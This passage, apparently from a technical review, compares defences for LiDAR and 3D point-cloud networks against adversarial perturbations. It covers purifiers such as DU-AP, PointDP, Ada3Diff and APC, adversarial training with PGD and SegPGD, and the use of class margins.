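DU-AP did best on nine of the 13 classes, including people, riders and bikes. It recovered 77% of the lost IoU for people but only 35% for cars, where retraining recovered 69%. Gkillas and colleagues do not explain the difference. DU-AP's higher average therefore does not make it the better choice for a vehicle that has to avoid other cars. Retraining, however, left bikes and fences with a lower IoU than no defence. Putting a purifier in front of a retrained network might combine the strengths of both, but Gkillas and colleagues did not test this.

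### The vehicle test

Gkillas and colleagues also ran DU-AP on a test vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer designed for cars and robots. They collected scans during 20 minutes of city driving and attacked them with budgets of 1, 2 and 3. These scans had no hand-made labels, so they used LENet's predictions on the clean scans as the correct labels. The table shows IoU in per cent.

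| Budget | No defence | Retraining | ATOP | DU-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 54.1 |
| 2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 41.2 | 43.7 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 40.1 |

With these labels, LENet scores 100% on clean scans by definition. Measured from that score, DU-AP recovered 18% of the loss at the smallest budget, 12% at the next and 11% at the largest, far less than on the benchmarks. One likely reason is that LENet was trained on 64-beam scans and Gkillas and colleagues did not adapt it to the 16-beam sensor. They expected this to make the network more vulnerable, so they chose smaller budgets.

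The test measures whether labels stay the same under attack, not whether they are correct. If LENet labels a van as a building on the clean scan, a purifier that restores this mistake counts as a success. The test also puts retraining at a disadvantage, because a retrained network has different parameters and would label some points differently from the original LENet even without an attack. The drive does show that DU-AP runs on automotive hardware and still helps somewhat with an unfamiliar sensor.

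### Clean scans and informed attackers

A purifier has to process every scan because attacked scans are not identified in advance. Gkillas and colleagues do not report testing DU-AP on clean scans, and the "no attack" scores above come from LENet alone. Purified clean scans should score at least as high as purified scans with the smallest perturbation. If so, DU-AP lowers mIoU on clean scans by at most 3.8 points on SemanticKITTI and 5.6 on SemanticPOSS. Even a small average drop could matter if the added errors are mainly on poles or distant pedestrians.

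The larger gap is that every attack in the paper targets LENet alone. An informed attacker would compute the gradient of L(F(D(x)), y), where D is DU-AP and F is LENet. DU-AP runs only five rounds of additions and convolutions, which are differentiable, so the attacker would need neither BPDA nor EOT and would only have to backpropagate through a somewhat deeper network. The published scores therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the purifier, a condition under which DUP-Net also looked strong.

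Gkillas and colleagues tested only attacks that change range-image pixels to degrade the whole scene. They did not test attacks that hide an individual object or add objects, like the cardboard that Zhu, Miao and colleagues placed by the road. A purifier may be the wrong tool for added objects. Cardboard has a real surface with consistent distances, so a purifier that removed it might also remove a real obstacle.

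DU-AP is now part of GuardAI, an EU-funded project on the security of AI in vehicles and drones. In the project's *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) describe its methods as initial baselines and plan to test them in more realistic conditions.

### Diffusion purification

DU-AP takes five fixed steps from the attacked image towards a clean one. Diffusion purification first makes the input worse, by adding random noise that drowns out the attacker's changes, and then removes the noise and the changes together. If x is the clean cloud and δ the attacker's perturbation, the noisy cloud is

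xₜ = √ᾱₜ · (x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t grows. With ᾱₜ = 0.99, a perturbation of 0.05 stays at about 0.05, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, twice as large. A network trained on clean objects then removes the noise step by step. It has learned only what clean objects look like, so its output should resemble one whatever the attacker did.

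The number of noise steps must be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the details that distinguish one class from another. The main advantage of purification is that training requires no adversarial samples. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) notes that purification therefore does not depend on particular attacks, whereas adversarial training may fail against new ones.

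*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to point clouds of single objects. It adds noise for 10 steps of a 200-step schedule. An additional network, the encoder, summarises the incoming object as a list of numbers that guides the denoising. The test used six classifiers on ModelNet40 objects of 1,024 points each. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six classifiers. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

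| Attack | Accuracy with PointDP |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 78.5% |
| PGD through PointDP and the classifier, using BPDA | 77.1% |
| Nattack (black-box) | 76.8% |

Without PointDP, the classifiers averaged 92.5% accuracy on clean objects, so purification lowers accuracy by about five points. Most attacks reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to zero. PointDP resists the adaptive attack much better than DUP-Net does, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues ran the adaptive and black-box attacks on only 128 objects because the attacks require so much computation, so each classifier's score has a margin of error of about seven points.

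The adaptive attack may also have missed many adversarial samples. It did hardly more damage than the attack that ignored PointDP. On three of the six classifiers, it did less damage than the black-box attack, which is a warning sign of gradient obfuscation. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP relies on gradient obfuscation. They argue that sufficiently sophisticated obfuscation can still be a good defence, because noise at every denoising step is hard for BPDA and EOT to model. This protects against today's attacks, but they accept that stronger ones might break it. *PCLD* (2024) extends PointDP by training further diffusion models to purify the features in each layer of a classifier.

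### Matching the noise to the attack

PointDP adds the same amount of noise to every object. *Ada3Diff* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) chooses the amount by estimating how distorted the object is. It fits a plane through each point's 10 nearest neighbours and measures the point's distance from that plane. This distance is close to zero on a smooth surface and larger on a roughened one. The average distance over the object determines whether it receives 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps of noise. Ada3Diff then denoises the object. It runs the whole process four times in total.

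The table shows CurveNet's classification accuracy on ModelNet40. The first three attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.18. The AdvPC attack is designed to transfer between networks.

| Attack | No defence | IF-Defense | Fixed noise, 20 steps | Ada3Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 83.7% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| AdvPC | 0.9% | 62.3% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| AOF | 0.0% | 47.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
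| 200 points deleted | 75.2% | 77.6% | 75.4% | 78.1% |

Most of the improvement over IF-Defense comes from diffusion, since the version with fixed noise already reaches 83.6% under AOF. Adapting the noise adds about one or two percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues limited the noise to 10 steps, the adaptive version was never more than 0.9 percentage points better than the fixed one. Neither version helped much against point deletion, because the denoiser cannot restore a missing part in so few steps.

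Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD through Ada3Diff, using BPDA and 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 72.8%, 15 points lower than when PGD targeted only the classifier. They say the attack is not optimal because its gradient is approximate, and they do not mention averaging the gradient over several random draws. An attacker could also target the distortion estimate. If a whole patch of surface bends smoothly, every point stays close to its local plane, so Ada3Diff would add little noise. The medial-axis attack of Tang, Gao and colleagues moves whole patches in this way, but it appeared two years after Ada3Diff.

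### Counter-perturbations

Diffusion is slow because the denoising network must run many times. In *APC* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues propose a network that runs once and predicts a correction for every point. Adding the list of corrections C to the attacked cloud x′ gives the purified cloud, x̃ = x′ + C.

The network, called APC (adversarial point counterattack), gathers each point's nearest neighbours and turns them into local features. It then takes the maximum over all points to get one feature vector for the whole object, and combines the two to compute the point's correction. During training, it receives attacked objects paired with their clean originals and minimises

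L_ce + α · L_geo + β · L_sem

L_ce is the classification loss. L_geo averages the squared distance from each purified point to the nearest clean point. L_sem measures how much the classifier's features for the purified object differ from those for the clean one. Training updates only APC, not the classifier.

Jung and colleagues trained APC on three attacks and tested it on eleven. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40. The columns for attacked objects show the average over all eleven attacks.

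| Classifier | Clean, no defence | Clean, APC | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, outlier removal | Attacked, IF-Defense | Attacked, APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6% | 86.6% | 6.0% | 65.8% | 80.6% | 84.7% |
| PointNet++ | 89.1% | 87.8% | 41.4% | 75.1% | 82.3% | 84.9% |
| DGCNN | 90.1% | 87.4% | 14.6% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 83.4% |

On average, the eight attacks that APC had not seen in training did no more damage than the three it was trained on. Training on several attacks matters, because versions trained on a single attack averaged only 74.8% accuracy on the others. APC also works with classifiers it was not trained for, though less reliably than Jung and colleagues suggest. When they trained it with either PointNet++ or DGCNN and then placed it in front of PointNet, accuracy under attack was 77.2%, lower than the 80.6% that IF-Defense achieves without retraining.

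Jung and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacks use the classifier's gradients, but they report no attack that also computes gradients through APC. Such an attack looks feasible because APC uses no random noise and an attacker could treat its choice of neighbours as fixed at each step. APC runs outlier removal first, but an attacker could get around that step with the method already used to break DUP-Net.

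### What street scenes would require

The papers on PointDP, Ada3Diff and APC report results only for classifying single objects, so the effect of these defenses on segmentation is unknown. Running time is the most obvious obstacle to using them on whole scenes. The times below come from different papers and were not all measured on the same hardware. Jung and colleagues measured those for APC, DUP-Net and IF-Defense.

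| Purifier | Input | Parameters | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DU-AP | One LiDAR scan | 0.05 million, as reported | Not reported |
| ATOP | One LiDAR scan | 5 million | Not reported |
| PointDP | Object of 1,024 points | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ada3Diff | Object of 1,024 points | Not reported | 0.68 s for 5 steps, 2.8 s for 20, plus 0.2 s to estimate distortion |
| APC | Object of 1,024 points | 0.2 million | 0.002 s |
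| DUP-Net | Object of 1,024 points | 0.8 million | 0.3 s |
| IF-Defense | Object of 1,024 points | 2.0 million | 3.2 s |

A scan of 100,000 points has about 98 times as many points as one of these objects. If processing time grew in proportion, Ada3Diff would need one to five minutes per scan, but the whole system has only 100 milliseconds. The actual time would be lower, because a graphics processor can handle many points in parallel and the measurements used one from 2018. Still, the gap is so large that diffusion on raw points is more realistic for recorded data than for a moving car. By the same calculation, APC would need about 0.2 seconds, which parallel processing could plausibly reduce to under 100 milliseconds.

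The noise would also need a new scale. Tests on single objects rescale each object to a fixed size. If a 100-metre scene were rescaled in the same way, a budget of 0.05 would mean 2.5 metres instead of a few centimetres. A scene purifier therefore needs noise measured in metres, and one value may not suit every object. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres would hardly affect the shape of a building, but it would mix the points of a kerb with those of the road beside it.

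Such mixing matters more in segmentation than in classification. If the denoiser moves a point from the kerb onto the road, the network may label it as road, and the vehicle would assign that label to the point's original position. APC would face a similar problem during training, because L_geo is low when a point is near any clean point, even one on another object. For scenes, the loss could instead compare each point with its own original position, which is known for every point the attacker moved.

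The hardest requirement may be a good model of normal scenes. ModelNet40 provides 9,843 training objects, all complete and free of noise. A street scan contains a varying number of partly hidden objects at very different point densities, and the purifier must preserve unusual ones, such as a fallen tree. In tests by Jung and colleagues on ScanObjectNN, a collection of real scanned objects with missing parts, IF-Defense reduced PointNet's accuracy on clean objects from 80.4% to 43.3%, probably because IF-Defense's model of shapes did not fit incomplete scans. APC, which Jung and colleagues trained on the real scans, left accuracy at 80.6%.

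Range images avoid some of these problems. They have a fixed size, each pixel keeps its place, and image networks process them quickly. *LiDAR-SPD* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a range-image projection with a diffusion model to protect LiDAR object detectors. It is the closest existing method to a diffusion purifier for whole-scene segmentation, but detectors need only enough points to place a box around each vehicle.

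Diffusion models still produce imperfect range images. Segmentation networks scored very poorly on the scans that Bouras and colleagues generated, even without an attack. Purification would preserve much more of the scene because it starts from a real scan and adds only a little noise. But if the purified scans still differed from real ones in the same way, the purifier could reduce segmentation accuracy more than the attack does. The segmentation network might then need further training on purified scans.

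Bouras and colleagues' attack also exposes a limit of purification in general. A purifier learns what normal scans look like and moves unusual inputs towards them, but this attack is designed to produce scans that already look normal, so the purifier has less to correct. Part of the method would also help an attacker who targets a diffusion purifier directly. The model's decoder, which turns the compressed scan back into a range image, contains a rounding step that blocks gradients, and Bouras and colleagues bypass it to compute the gradient they need.

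## Adversarial training for segmentation

Adversarial training changes the segmentation network by training it on attacked samples with their correct labels, whereas a purifier adds a module in front of an unchanged network. The adversarially trained network runs at its normal speed, which is an advantage when a vehicle has 100 milliseconds per scan. The method requires extra work during training, so Xu and colleagues left it out of their defence tests.

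### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss low on clean clouds. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it low on the worst cloud an attacker can make within the budget:

min_θ E [ max_{D(R) ≤ ε} (1/N) · Σᵢ L(F_θ(X + R)ᵢ, yᵢ) ]

E is the average over all training clouds X, R is the attacker's change, N is the number of points, and L is the loss at one point with the correct label yᵢ. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so PGD approximates it.

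One training step works as follows:

1. The training program takes a few labelled clouds and adds a small random change to each.
2. It keeps θ fixed and runs K steps of PGD, which raise the loss while keeping the change within the budget.
3. It passes the attacked clouds through the network and compares the output with the original, correct labels.
4. It computes the gradient of this loss with respect to θ and updates the network to lower the loss.
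5. It discards the attacked clouds.

By the time the same cloud comes up again, the network has changed, so the program makes a new adversarial sample against the current network. Many versions also train on clean data to limit the loss of accuracy on clouds that haven't been attacked.

The original labels stay correct only if the perturbation budget is small. A kerb point that moves by one centimetre is still part of the kerb, but one that moves by 30 centimetres may end up in the gutter or on the road. Keeping the kerb label would then train the network on a wrong label. The budget therefore has to be small compared with the smallest details that the network should still recognise.

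### Training time

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Croce and colleagues note that training with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The attack timings of Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of what this means for point clouds. One step of their bounded attack took 0.3 seconds on a workstation with two Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, so 50 steps take 15 seconds per cloud. The part of S3DIS that they attacked has 78.6 million points, or about 19,000 clouds of 4,096 points. For a round 20,000 clouds:

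| Attack steps per cloud | Time per cloud | One pass through 20,000 clouds | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 s | 3.5 days | 347 days |
| 7 | 2.1 s | 12 hours | 49 days |

These illustrative figures cover only the attack, and nobody measured them during training. They are probably too high for a well-organised training run, because Xu and colleagues attacked two of their three networks one cloud at a time, and a graphics card does more work per second on larger batches. A newer card or a faster network would shorten the times further.

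Whether adversarial training is practical therefore depends on the number of attack steps. Published attacks on scene networks use many steps. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) used 50 on the indoor datasets ScanNet and S3DIS and 30 on SemanticKITTI. Training with that many would be slow, but training with only a few may not produce samples hard enough to learn from.

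### Misclassified points and SegPGD

A short attack is weaker in segmentation than in classification because points that are already mislabelled dominate the summed cross-entropy loss. In adversarial training, the network is therefore trained on samples in which much of the scene is barely attacked.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, proposed a remedy for photographs. At every step, their attack splits the pixels into those the network labels correctly (the set C) and those it labels wrongly (the set W), and weights their losses differently:

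L = ((1 − λ)/N) · Σ_{i in C} Lᵢ + (λ/N) · Σ_{i in W} Lᵢ

The weight λ grows during the attack. At step t of T, it is

λ(t) = (t − 1) / (2T)

In the first step, λ is zero and only the correctly labelled pixels count. By the end, λ approaches one half, which would give correctly and incorrectly labelled pixels equal weight.

Suppose a five-step attack on 100 points has changed the predicted labels of 40 after its first step. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.02 at those points and 0.8 at the other 60. With cross-entropy, each point contributes a gradient of size 1 minus this probability, so the wrong points contribute 40 · 0.98 = 39.2 and the correct ones 60 · 0.2 = 12. More than three quarters of the total comes from points where the attacker has nothing left to gain. At the second step, SegPGD weights the wrong points by λ = 0.1 and the correct ones by 1 − λ = 0.9. The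 contributions become 3.9 and 10.8, so the correctly labelled points account for almost three quarters of the total.

Ignoring misclassified pixels at every step would be simpler, but Gu and colleagues found that this works less well, because some of those pixels become correctly classified again after a few steps. Croce and colleagues warn of the same problem, yet their own attack that ignores misclassified pixels produced the lowest accuracy of five single attacks in 11 of 18 tests. That attack ran for 300 steps and used a more elaborate search, which may have made up for the pixels that became correct again.

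Gu and colleagues then used SegPGD to make samples for adversarial training. The table shows the mIoU (%) of PSPNet, an image-segmentation network, on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The test attack was ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the number of steps varies by column.

| Attack used in training | No attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
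| None | 74.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.3 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.9 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.2 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 23.1 |

Networks trained with three steps appear more robust than those trained with seven when tested with 10 steps, but the order reverses at 100 steps. The network trained on three-step PGD then loses nearly all its robustness, while both networks trained with seven steps lose only about three or four more points.

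On Cityscapes, SegPGD raised the score under the 100-step attack by nine points when training used three steps, but by only 0.3 when it used seven. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the gains were 0.6 points with three steps and 2.3 with seven. SegPGD's reweighting helps, but how much is hard to predict. Going from three training steps to seven helped more than the reweighting in all four comparisons, adding 10 to 19 points on Cityscapes and 3 to 5 on PASCAL VOC, though it takes about twice as much computation.

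### Stronger tests and cheaper training on images

Croce and colleagues later found that some image-segmentation networks that had seemed robust were not. One was DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training that adds extra branches to the network. In tests by Gu and colleagues, DDC-AT kept an mIoU of 10.5% on PASCAL VOC after 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The attacks of Croce and colleagues reduced this to zero, and to 0.1% with a budget of only 2/255. A PSPNet given ordinary adversarial training with three attack steps also fell to zero at 4/255. Croce and colleagues could not test the SegPGD-trained networks, which were not publicly available, so the scores of those networks might also fall under a stronger attack.

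Their own training experiments show what real robustness requires. The table gives the mIoU in per cent on PASCAL VOC for a newer network, UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. The backbone extracts features and usually starts from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Here it started from either an ordinary classifier or an adversarially trained one. The cost column multiplies the number of passes through the data by one more than the number of attack steps, so 50 passes of ordinary training, which has no attack steps, would give 50.

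| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Passes | Cost | No attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

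Adversarial training from an ordinary classifier achieved nothing with two attack steps and 50 passes. Starting from a robust classifier, the same number of steps and passes gave an mIoU of 60.8%, slightly higher than the ordinary classifier reached with six times as many passes. The claim that robust initialisation cuts training time by up to a factor of six comes from this comparison. It excludes the time needed to train the robust classifier, which is reasonable for images because many such classifiers are free to download.

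The mIoU without an attack fell only slightly, from 77.2% with ordinary training to 75.2% with robust initialisation and five attack steps. Robustness also depended on the network. At a budget of 8/255, PSPNet reached 11.2% and UPerNet 34.6% with the same robust initialisation, number of attack steps and number of passes.

Results were much weaker on ADE20K, a more difficult dataset. The best UPerNet there had an mIoU of 31.7% without an attack, 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255.

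Croce and colleagues also tried adversarial training with the losses from their new attacks and found no improvement over plain cross-entropy. The gradient of one of those losses shrinks as a pixel's prediction becomes more wrong, which helps an attacker but means that training does little to correct the network's worst errors. SegPGD avoids this problem because it changes only the loss used to generate adversarial samples and keeps the ordinary loss for updating the network.

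These results all come from photographs, and point clouds differ in two ways that could matter. First, moving a 3D point can change which neighbours the network gathers, whereas the pixels in a photograph stay on a fixed grid. Second, robust starting networks are harder to find. A range-view network could in principle start from a robust ImageNet classifier, because both process images, but a classifier trained to resist small colour changes may not resist small changes in distance. Point-based and voxel-based networks would need a robust starting network of their own. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* lists work that combines adversarial training with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. This approach might provide such a starting network, since unlabelled scans are plentiful.

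### Blurred range images as training samples

In their 2022 RangeNet++ study, Zhou and colleagues trained a LiDAR segmentation network on altered scans, but without the min-max procedure. They changed both the network's input and its training data.

RangeNet++ normally receives five values for every pixel: the distance, the three coordinates and the reflected intensity. The study added six more that describe the local shape of the surface. For each pixel, the program forms four triangles from the pixel's own point and its neighbours above, below, left and right. It computes the normal of each triangle, a vector at right angles to its surface, and then the cosine of the angle between the normals in each of the six possible pairs. The cosines are all 1 or −1 on a flat wall and take values in between at a corner or on a curved surface. The program needs no neighbour search because the neighbours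 are already next to each other in the image.

The second change adds what the study calls general adversarial samples. Each pixel pᵢ moves towards its eight neighbours pⱼ:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + α · (1/8) · Σⱼ (pⱼ − pᵢ)

The pixel keeps its value when α = 0 and takes the average value of its neighbours when α = 1. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a pedestrian has a distance of 20 metres, and three of its eight neighbours belong to a wall at 30 metres. The average difference is 3 · 10/8 = 3.75 metres, so with α = 0.5 the pixel moves to about 21.9 metres. A pixel in the middle of a flat wall hardly moves. The method therefore blurs the image, mostly at the edges of objects, and α does not limit the change in metres as a perturbation budget would.

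Zhou and colleagues trained three versions of the network for 100 passes over six sequences of SemanticKITTI and tested them on four others. For the test attack, they used the same blur and chose α at random between 0 and 1 for each image. The table shows the IoU in per cent for selected classes before and after the attack, followed by the mIoU and the accuracy.

| Class or measure | RangeNet++ | With local shape | With local shape and blurred samples |
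|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 80.2 / 60.1 | 79.1 / 67.1 | 80.2 / 79.8 |
| Person | 15.1 / 10.8 | 12.3 / 8.8 | 13.9 / 14.1 |
| Bicyclist | 35.4 / 16.8 | 33.8 / 25.5 | 33.9 / 33.6 |
| Motorcycle | 34.5 / 10.6 | 34.2 / 20.3 | 30.6 / 29.8 |
| Bicycle | 16.4 / 7.5 | 15.9 / 7.2 | 16.6 / 12.4 |
| Road | 89.8 / 73.0 | 91.0 / 77.1 | 90.1 / 90.3 |
| Trunk | 37.8 / 34.3 | 39.5 / 37.3 | 32.0 / 32.6 |
| mIoU | 40.7 / 27.0 | 41.2 / 31.7 | 40.5 / 40.1 |
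| Accuracy | 83.4 / 67.7 | 85.0 / 74.5 | 84.9 / 84.9 |

Local shape raised the mIoU under attack by 4.7 points, and the blurred samples added another 8.4. The study did not test the blurred samples without local shape, so it is unclear whether they would help on their own. In another test, with fixed values of α from 0.2 to 1, the mIoU of all three versions fell as α rose, and the version with both changes kept the highest score.

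Training on blurred samples restored almost all of the lost performance, because the test used the same blur. This shows that RangeNet++ can learn to label blurred range images, which may be useful in itself. The study did not test whether the network resists an attacker, who would use gradients to find a change it had not seen. Some classes also scored poorly despite the high average. Even without an attack, the IoU for people was about 15% at best, and no version of the network recognised any motorcyclists.

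The blur does not depend on the network. Zhou and colleagues count this as a strength, because the samples work against any network and take little time to make. The blur takes a single averaging operation, while each step of PGD takes a forward and a backward pass. But because the blur does not adapt to the network, it produces the same kind of sample however much the network improves. In min-max training, PGD searches for new weaknesses at every training step, so a network cannot succeed by learning one type of distortion.

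Gkillas and colleagues used this method as the retraining baseline they compared with DU-AP. It recovered 40% to 50% of the mIoU that LENet lost to PGD, so some of the protection seems to extend to gradient attacks, at least weak ones.

### Lessons from object classifiers

Researchers have tried adversarial training on single objects since at least 2019. Liu and colleagues trained PointNet on clean objects and samples from a one-step attack. This reduced the network's error rate under that attack from 39.8% to 7.3%, and its error rate on clean objects was 0.5%. The training helped less against the iterative version of the attack, where the error rate fell from 74.2% to 37.1%. Under an iterative attack with normalised gradients, it fell only from 64.5% to 59.1%. Outlier removal did better against six of the seven attacks tested, although none of those attacks took the filter into account.

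Point clouds also allow attacks that photographs do not, since an attacker can add or delete points as well as move them. Ji and colleagues therefore proposed hybrid training. They divide the objects of each class into three equal groups and apply a different attack to each group. The attacks add 200 points, delete the 300 most important points, or move points by PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20. All three attacks exceed the limits used in the benchmark's tests. The training set combines the altered objects with the clean ones.

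The paper's main result, an average accuracy of 83.45%, comes from a larger system that combines hybrid training with outlier removal and rebuilds each object with ConvONet, the shape network used in IF-Defense. Hybrid training alone averaged 79.35%, compared with 67.06% without a defence. All three averages include results on clean objects.

The 79.35% may itself be wrong. For four of the eight classifiers, the results match the IF-Defense results to two decimal places under two attacks and are close to them under others, which suggests a copying error. The next table therefore shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of only the other four classifiers (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv) under seven of the eleven attacks.

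| Attack | Part of the training | No defence | Hybrid training | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 19.7 | 79.8 | 72.8 |
| Points deleted | Yes | 70.2 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| Points added | Yes | 78.2 | 86.4 | 87.9 |
| AOF (coarse shape) | No | 57.2 | 75.8 | 82.9 |
| KNN (few outliers) | No | 60.3 | 75.4 | 86.3 |
| L3A (moves points) | No | 48.8 | 56.6 | 76.6 |
| SIA (moves points along the surface) | No | 31.2 | 54.4 | 79.3 |

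Hybrid training worked best against the attacks used in training. It also helped against other attacks, but the classifiers still misclassified more than 40% of objects under L3A and SIA. Filtering and rebuilding the objects recovered most of this lost accuracy but lowered accuracy under PGD by seven points. Combining training with cleaning may therefore protect against more attacks than either does alone, at least on single objects. But the benchmark is black-box, so it doesn't test the trained classifiers against attacks that use their own gradients.

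Hybrid training on scenes would require deciding how to label each added point, which isn't necessary for classifiers. If the added points imitate cardboard beside a parked car, the training program could give them their own label or leave them out of the loss. It would then penalise the network only when the added points changed the labels of the car. This would directly address Zhu and colleagues' attack. Deleted points are simpler to handle because the remaining points keep their labels.

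*PointCAT* (2022) combines adversarial training with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to inputs that belong together and different features to those that don't. The method recognises whole objects, whereas segmentation would require comparing individual points. This is harder near boundaries, where, for example, a kerb point's features already contain information about the road next to it.

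### Gradient obfuscation during training

During adversarial training, the loss can fall because the network becomes less sensitive to changes in the input, which is the goal. But it can also fall because the network learns to obfuscate its gradients, so that the training attack no longer finds harmful samples. Both make the attacked samples easier to label, so it is impossible to tell from the training loss alone which has happened.

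Gu and colleagues describe this problem for image classifiers trained with a standard one-step attack. Such a classifier may resist only one-step attacks, and it is sometimes more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones because the direction of the change reveals the correct label. Multi-step attacks make this less likely. Croce and colleagues say that gradient obfuscation is typically not an issue for adversarially trained image networks, and they test these networks with gradient attacks alone.

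The same assurance does not hold for point clouds. Sun, Nie and colleagues, who designed PointDP, concluded in 2023 that adversarial training of 3D networks suffers from gradient obfuscation. Consistent with this, in earlier tests by Sun, Koenig and colleagues, the adversarially trained PointNet that combined features by their median resisted a one-step attack far better than a 200-step one. Earlier results from Liu and colleagues show a similar gap between one-step and iterative attacks, though their network may simply have needed harder training samples.

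Segmentation networks for scenes could make the problem worse, because random sampling and voxels make their gradients less reliable even before adversarial training. Mahima and colleagues did less damage to MinkUNet by attacking it directly than by using samples made on PointNet++. If PGD is that weak during training, the network learns from samples that rarely fool it. Adding samples made on other networks could reduce this risk. Testing the trained network would also require transferred samples and a gradient-free attack, since obfuscation may defeat the attack used in training.

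### The missing experiment on scenes

No published study appears to have trained a segmentation network with the full min-max procedure on S3DIS, ScanNet or SemanticKITTI and then tested it against strong attacks. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) may come close, since it uses adversarial changes to enlarge the training data, but it does so to improve predictions on data unlike the training set rather than to resist an attacker.

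The closest work on LiDAR segmentation protects the training process. *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Point Cloud Segmentation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn from labelled synthetic scans and then adapt to unlabelled real scans. The attacker corrupts the synthetic scans by using a version of PGD to move the points, with larger changes farther from the sensor. The data also contain wrong labels in which a network has high confidence. The real scans used for testing are clean.

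The corrupted data reduced the mIoU on SemanticKITTI from 32.3% to 15.3%. Li and colleagues raised it to 22.5% with a loss that gives more room to rare classes and a decoder that restores the shape of damaged clouds. On SemanticPOSS, the mIoU fell from 40.4% to 27.6%, and the defence raised it to 30.3%. These gains of 7.2 and 2.7 points are smaller than the 11.61 and 9.85 claimed in the paper's introduction. Selecting 90% of the synthetic classes during adaptation, instead of half as in the original method, achieved much of the improvement without the defence, giving 19.9% on SemanticKITTI and 29.3% on SemanticPOSS. On SemanticKITTI, the defence lowered the IoU for people from 18.5% to 14.3%.

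This experiment shows how much the labels matter in adversarial training. Adversarial samples with correct labels can make a network more robust, but here, training on altered scans with wrong labels cut the mIoU by more than half on one dataset and by nearly a third on the other. The experiment did not test attacks on a finished network.

Computing time alone no longer explains why the full experiment has not been done. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (2021) lists 1,201 training scans for ScanNet. At 0.3 seconds per step, seven attack steps on each scan would take 42 minutes per pass, or under three days for 100 passes. Whole rooms contain far more than 4,096 points, so the real time would be longer but still manageable for a research group. The same team's attacks on scene networks limit each point's movement in metres, so a suitable attack for the training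 loop already exists. A first study could train one network with three, seven and 20 attack steps and test each version with at least 100 attack steps, as in the image experiments. This would show whether the extra training steps make point labels more robust or only make the training attack fail.

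## Network designs and losses that keep classes apart

Adversarial training relies on attacked samples. Other defences change the network's structure or loss so that its features for different classes lie far apart. Zhou and colleagues also changed the network when they added surface-shape inputs to RangeNet++, but those inputs give it more information and do not directly separate the classes.

### Margins

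Suppose a single feature separates road from pedestrians. Road points have values near 0, pedestrian points have values near 4, and the boundary is at 2. A pedestrian point with the value 3.5 has a margin of 1.5, which is its distance from the boundary. If moving the point by one centimetre changes the feature by at most 0.3, an attacker has to move it at least 5 centimetres to change its label.

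More generally, the label cannot change as long as

L · ‖δ‖ < m

where m is the margin, δ is the change to the input, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify such a change. Separating the classes therefore helps only if L does not grow as well. Multiplying every feature by two would double the margin in the example to 3, but a movement of one centimetre could then change the feature by 0.6, and the attacker would still need 5 centimetres.

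In segmentation, δ includes changes to every neighbour that influences the point's predicted label. If an attacker moves 256 points by the same distance, the Euclidean length of δ is √256 = 16 times what it would be for one point. A margin that protects against moving the point alone may therefore be far too small.

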